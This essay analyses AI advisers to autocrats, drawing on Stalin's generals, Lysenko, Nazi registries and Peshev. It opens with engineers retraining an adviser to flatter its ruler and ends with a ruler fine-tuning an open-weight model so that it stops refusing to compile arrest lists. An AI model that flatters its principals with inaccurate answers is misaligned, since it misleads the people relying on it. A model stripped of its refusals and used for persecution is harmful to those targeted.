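Fear can also lead engineers to make an autocrat's AI adviser flatter him. Suppose they test the adviser on 1,000 questions, and 30 of its answers contradict something he has said in public. Nobody orders them to change those answers, but they are afraid of how he would react, so they retrain the model until all 30 agree with him. The model still answers the other 970 questions correctly, so it does well on general tests, but the ruler no longer gets the answers that his ministers would also have withheld.

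He could prevent this by keeping an unaltered copy of an open model on a computer in his office and comparing its answers with the official adviser's. This would cost him very little, but he would have to want to do it and exempt himself from any rule that chatbots must repeat the state's doctrine. A ruler who is out to enrich himself might well do so, since he loses money when the figures are wrong. A fanatic who regards certain answers as treason has less reason to keep a machine that gives them.

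### Would he believe it?

Research on how people treat advice from machines has had mixed results. In 2015 Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey reported that people who had watched a statistical model make mistakes became less willing to rely on it than on a human forecaster, even when the model had done better. In 2019 Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore found that people gave more weight to numerical advice if they thought it came from an algorithm. This preference weakened when the alternative was their own judgement. National security professionals relied on the algorithm less than ordinary people did, which made their forecasts less accurate.

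A ruler is more like those professionals than like the ordinary participants, because he is used to forecasting and has his own opinion to weigh against the advice. But in the experiments, nobody's career or doctrine depended on the answers.

A machine does have one real advantage over a minister. When Peng Dehuai criticised the Great Leap Forward, Mao took it as an attack on his leadership. A ruler has less reason to suspect that a language model wants his job. He can also back down in private, without a rival watching. (An elected leader may have less privacy. UA.News' *Trump May Have Made Decisions on Running the Country Based on AI*, relaying Politico, reports that two senior House Democrats asked Trump to preserve his conversations with chatbots.)

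The ruler may instead suspect the people who built the model. Suppose he thinks there is a 10% chance of famine in some province and a 30% chance that foreign engineers have slanted the model against him. A slanted model would report a famine 90% of the time, whether or not there was one. An unslanted model would report a famine 90% of the time when there was one and 5% of the time when there wasn't. The model now reports a famine.

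If he trusted it completely, he should raise his estimate of a famine to 67%. With his suspicions, he should raise it only to

$$\frac{0.1\times0.9}{0.1\times0.9+0.9\times(0.3\times0.9+0.7\times0.05)}\approx 25\%.$$

By the same reasoning, his estimate of the chance that the model is slanted rises from 30% to 74%. The report has increased his suspicion of the model more than his belief in a famine, even though he has reasoned correctly. If he had started out 80% sure the model was slanted, the report would have raised his estimate of a famine only from 10% to 12%.

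Hitler reasoned this way, but more crudely. In 1921 *The Times* of London showed that the *Protocols of the Elders of Zion*, the supposed record of a Jewish plan to rule the world, was a forgery. In *Mein Kampf*, Hitler treated a newspaper's repeated claims that the document was forged as the best proof that it was genuine. A better-informed adviser who repeats the refutation will not persuade someone who reasons like this.

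Suspicion of a model's makers can be reasonable, since models do absorb slants from their training text, as the research on state media shows. A ruler who doubts a report of famine could ask models from rival countries, because an American and a Chinese company are unlikely to have made up the same famine. He could also send someone to look, but both methods work only if he wants to find out.

### How much dogma costs

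Some writers on fanaticism expect competition to solve part of the problem. A regime that punishes inconvenient findings makes worse decisions and drives away talented people. If rulers come to rely on AI, those who force it to conform to their ideology may lose to rivals who let it follow the evidence.

Suppose a plan rests on ten assumptions and fails if any of them is wrong. An open-minded government gets each assumption right 95% of the time, so its plans succeed about 60% of the time. A dogmatic government does as well on eight of them but takes the other two from doctrine, which is right only half the time. Its plans succeed about 17% of the time. An AI adviser that must agree with the doctrine cannot correct those two assumptions, even if it is excellent at everything else.

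But a regime can exempt from its ideology whatever it most needs to get right. In August 1948 the agronomist Trofim Lysenko, with Stalin's backing, had genetics banned from Soviet biology as a bourgeois science. Party philosophers then prepared a conference for March 1949 to condemn much of modern physics in similar terms, but the authorities cancelled it. According to a later recollection, the head of the bomb project had warned that rejecting relativity and quantum mechanics would mean giving up the bomb. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949. Biologists could not teach genetics freely again until the 1960s.

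The difference probably lay in how quickly and visibly each error would show. A bomb built on bad physics fails in front of witnesses on the day of the test. If bad biology reduces the wheat crop, officials can blame the weather or saboteurs for years. (People often say that Nazi Germany failed to build a bomb because it rejected "Jewish physics". This is doubtful, because Werner Heisenberg and his colleagues went on using the theories whatever the party thought of them. Driving so many physicists abroad probably did more harm.)

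AI could make this division easier to maintain. A ruler's engineers could train one model to design missiles and another to teach history. A single model might also learn from its training which subjects require evidence and which require doctrine, much as Soviet scientists did. The regime's dogma would then do harm mainly in farming, medicine and other fields where the victims are ordinary people, who cannot vote the regime out.

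For competition to remove a dogmatic regime, a rival also has to defeat it. North Korea has been much poorer than South Korea for decades, but its government has lasted since 1948, and its nuclear weapons now discourage anyone from removing it. Dogmatism therefore seems to be a handicap that makes fanatics less likely to lead the world in technology, but it is a much weaker reason to expect a fanatical regime to reform or disappear.

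### Stalin, Hitler and their generals

Stalin's conduct of the Second World War gives a rough idea of what happens when a ruler starts listening to his advisers. Early in the war, he overruled them. In July 1941 Georgy Zhukov urged him to give up Kiev. Stalin refused, and Zhukov left his post as chief of the general staff. In September the Germans encircled the city's defenders and claimed about 665,000 prisoners. In May 1942 the general staff asked Stalin to halt an offensive near Kharkov. He let it continue and lost the equivalent of another army group.

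Stalin then changed his methods. In August 1942 he made Zhukov his deputy supreme commander, and in October he stopped political commissars from sharing command with officers. In the spring of 1943 he was inclined to attack first near Kursk. Zhukov and other generals persuaded him to wait behind prepared defences, and the German offensive in July failed.

Hitler, by contrast, trusted his generals less as the war went on. He took personal command of the army in December 1941. In September 1942, after quarrels over the summer campaign, he dismissed his chief of staff, Franz Halder, stopped eating with his generals, and brought in stenographers to record what everyone said. He lost most of his remaining trust in them after officers tried to kill him in July 1944. In January 1945 Heinz Guderian showed him an estimate of the Soviet forces massing in Poland. By Guderian's account, Hitler said that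 the man who had compiled it belonged in a lunatic asylum. The Soviet offensive began within days and reached the Oder, some 70 kilometres from Berlin, by the end of the month.

Guderian's story may be self-serving, since German generals blamed Hitler in their memoirs for many mistakes they had shared. Better listening very likely helped Stalin win, but he also had more modern tanks and more American supplies in 1943 than in 1941. He listened better after he had come close to losing the war and could see which generals won battles. He had not become gentler, and his officers still had good reason to fear him.

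By 1944 Stalin was taking better advice about the war than ever before, but his new respect for experts did not change how he treated his own people. In February his police put nearly half a million Chechens and Ingush on trains to Central Asia in about a week, as punishment for alleged collaboration with the Germans. In May they deported more than 180,000 Crimean Tatars in three days. The deportations were among the most efficiently organised crimes of his rule, and tens of thousands of the deportees died.

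### Means and aims

Zhukov advised Stalin on how to reach a goal that Stalin had already chosen. A ruler can badly want this kind of advice and have no use for advice on whether the goal is right. Even if he gets into the habit of listening to the first, he may not listen to the second.

The AI systems that governments describe mostly advise on how to achieve a government's aims. The Emirati system links each proposal to "the UAE's national priorities", which presumably come from the government. According to Știrile ProTV, the Pentagon's head of AI said in June that the department had used Grok in the war with Iran to help deploy forces and choose targets. Any government would want this kind of help from an adviser, but it means that training a model to be candid may leave the government's aims unchallenged, because the model can report truthfully that a plan will work without anyone asking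 whether the plan should be carried out.

The two kinds of advice overlap, and much hope depends on the overlap. Suppose a ruler plans to deport a minority to protect the country's security, because he believes the minority is helping an enemy. If an adviser shows that the minority is loyal, the reason for deporting it disappears. But if the ruler wants the minority gone and uses security as the excuse, he will look for another excuse. An adviser could tell the difference by asking the ruler what he would do if the accusation proved false, although few people at a dictator's court would want to ask.

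Advice about the likely outcome of a war can also change what a ruler attempts. If he learns that he would lose, he may not start it, whatever he thinks of his neighbours. Saddam Hussein might have stayed out of Kuwait if he had believed the officer who warned him in 1990. But while accurate advice should prevent wars that a ruler would have lost, it may also encourage him to start wars that he had wrongly thought hopeless.

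### Harm by error and harm by intention

Whether honest advice saves lives depends heavily on whether the ruler intends the harm. Some of the worst harm under autocrats was unintended. Mao, for example, did not want to export grain that China did not have. Other harm was intentional, as in Stalin's purges and the Holocaust. An honest adviser can reduce unintended harm by correcting the ruler's errors, but may increase intentional harm by finding victims faster and organising deportations better.

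Suppose candid advice prevents 60% of the deaths a ruler causes by error but leads him to cause 50% more deaths deliberately. The table applies these invented rates to two rulers who would cause the same number of deaths without the advice.

| | Deaths by error | Intended deaths | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blundering ruler, badly advised | 1,000,000 | 200,000 | 1,200,000 |
| Blundering ruler, well advised | 400,000 | 300,000 | 700,000 |
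| Murderous ruler, badly advised | 200,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,200,000 |
| Murderous ruler, well advised | 80,000 | 1,500,000 | 1,580,000 |

The same adviser saves half a million people in one country and causes 380,000 deaths in the other. In practice, mistaken and intended harm are also hard to separate. By the summer of 1959 Mao knew why his officials were lying to him, so the later famine deaths were no longer simply a mistake, even if he never wanted them.

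Accurate information helped the Nazis kill. The Netherlands had an unusually complete population register, which recorded who was Jewish after the occupiers ordered Jews to register. About three-quarters of Dutch Jews died, compared with about a quarter of the Jews in France. Historians give several reasons for the difference, including the flat Dutch landscape and the type of occupation government, but the register made hiding harder. In March 1943, members of the Dutch resistance risked their lives to set fire to Amsterdam's registry office.

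Flattery can also make deliberate killing worse. In July 1937 Stalin's police chief issued an order with regional quotas for about 76,000 executions. Regional police chiefs, eager to show zeal, asked for larger quotas, and by November 1938 they had shot roughly 387,000 people under that order. They justified the killings with confessions to plots that did not exist. An honest adviser could have told Stalin that the plots were invented. Stalin might not have cared, since he had authorised the torture that produced the confessions, but the case shows that candour doesn't always make terror more efficient, because more accurate reports could reduce killing that depends on false ones.

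This supports the claim that persecution usually rests on false beliefs, which is the best reply to the pessimistic view. People who persecute a minority tend to accuse it of something, and facts can weaken the accusation. They may do so even if the leader can't be persuaded, because many of his followers are opportunists or half-believers. A model that every official could consult might undermine the story the leader depends on, so he would probably keep the candid version for himself.

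Correspondence from the occupied Baltic region suggests how a committed regime treats inconvenient facts. In November 1941 Hinrich Lohse, the German commissioner there, asked the ministry in Berlin whether he was to kill all the Jews regardless of economic interests, such as the army's need for skilled workers in its arms factories. The ministry answered in December that economic considerations should not, as a matter of principle, affect the question. It had received accurate advice about the harm to the German war effort, understood it, and set it aside because killing the Jews had become an aim in itself.

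An adviser can also refuse to help, which has worked for human officials, at least where the ruler was not a fanatic. In March 1943 Bulgaria's government was about to hand the country's Jews over to Germany. Dimitar Peshev, the deputy speaker of parliament, confronted the interior minister and gathered the signatures of 42 other deputies on a protest. The government suspended the deportations, and about 48,000 people survived, but it had already agreed to deport more than 11,000 Jews from territory that Bulgaria occupied. Peshev lost his post. His appeal to conscience was not the only influence on King Boris III. Church leaders had also protested, and the German defeat at Stalingrad had given the king a practical reason to hesitate.

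A model might refuse more consistently than most officials, since it cannot be afraid of losing its post. But Peshev mattered because the government needed his colleagues' support and could not quickly replace them. If a foreign company's model refuses to draw up lists of people to arrest, the ruler can take an open-weight model whose capabilities are only months behind and have his engineers train it not to refuse. Using an open model thus protects him from a developer that might mislead him or cut him off, but it also lets him avoid the developer's refusals.
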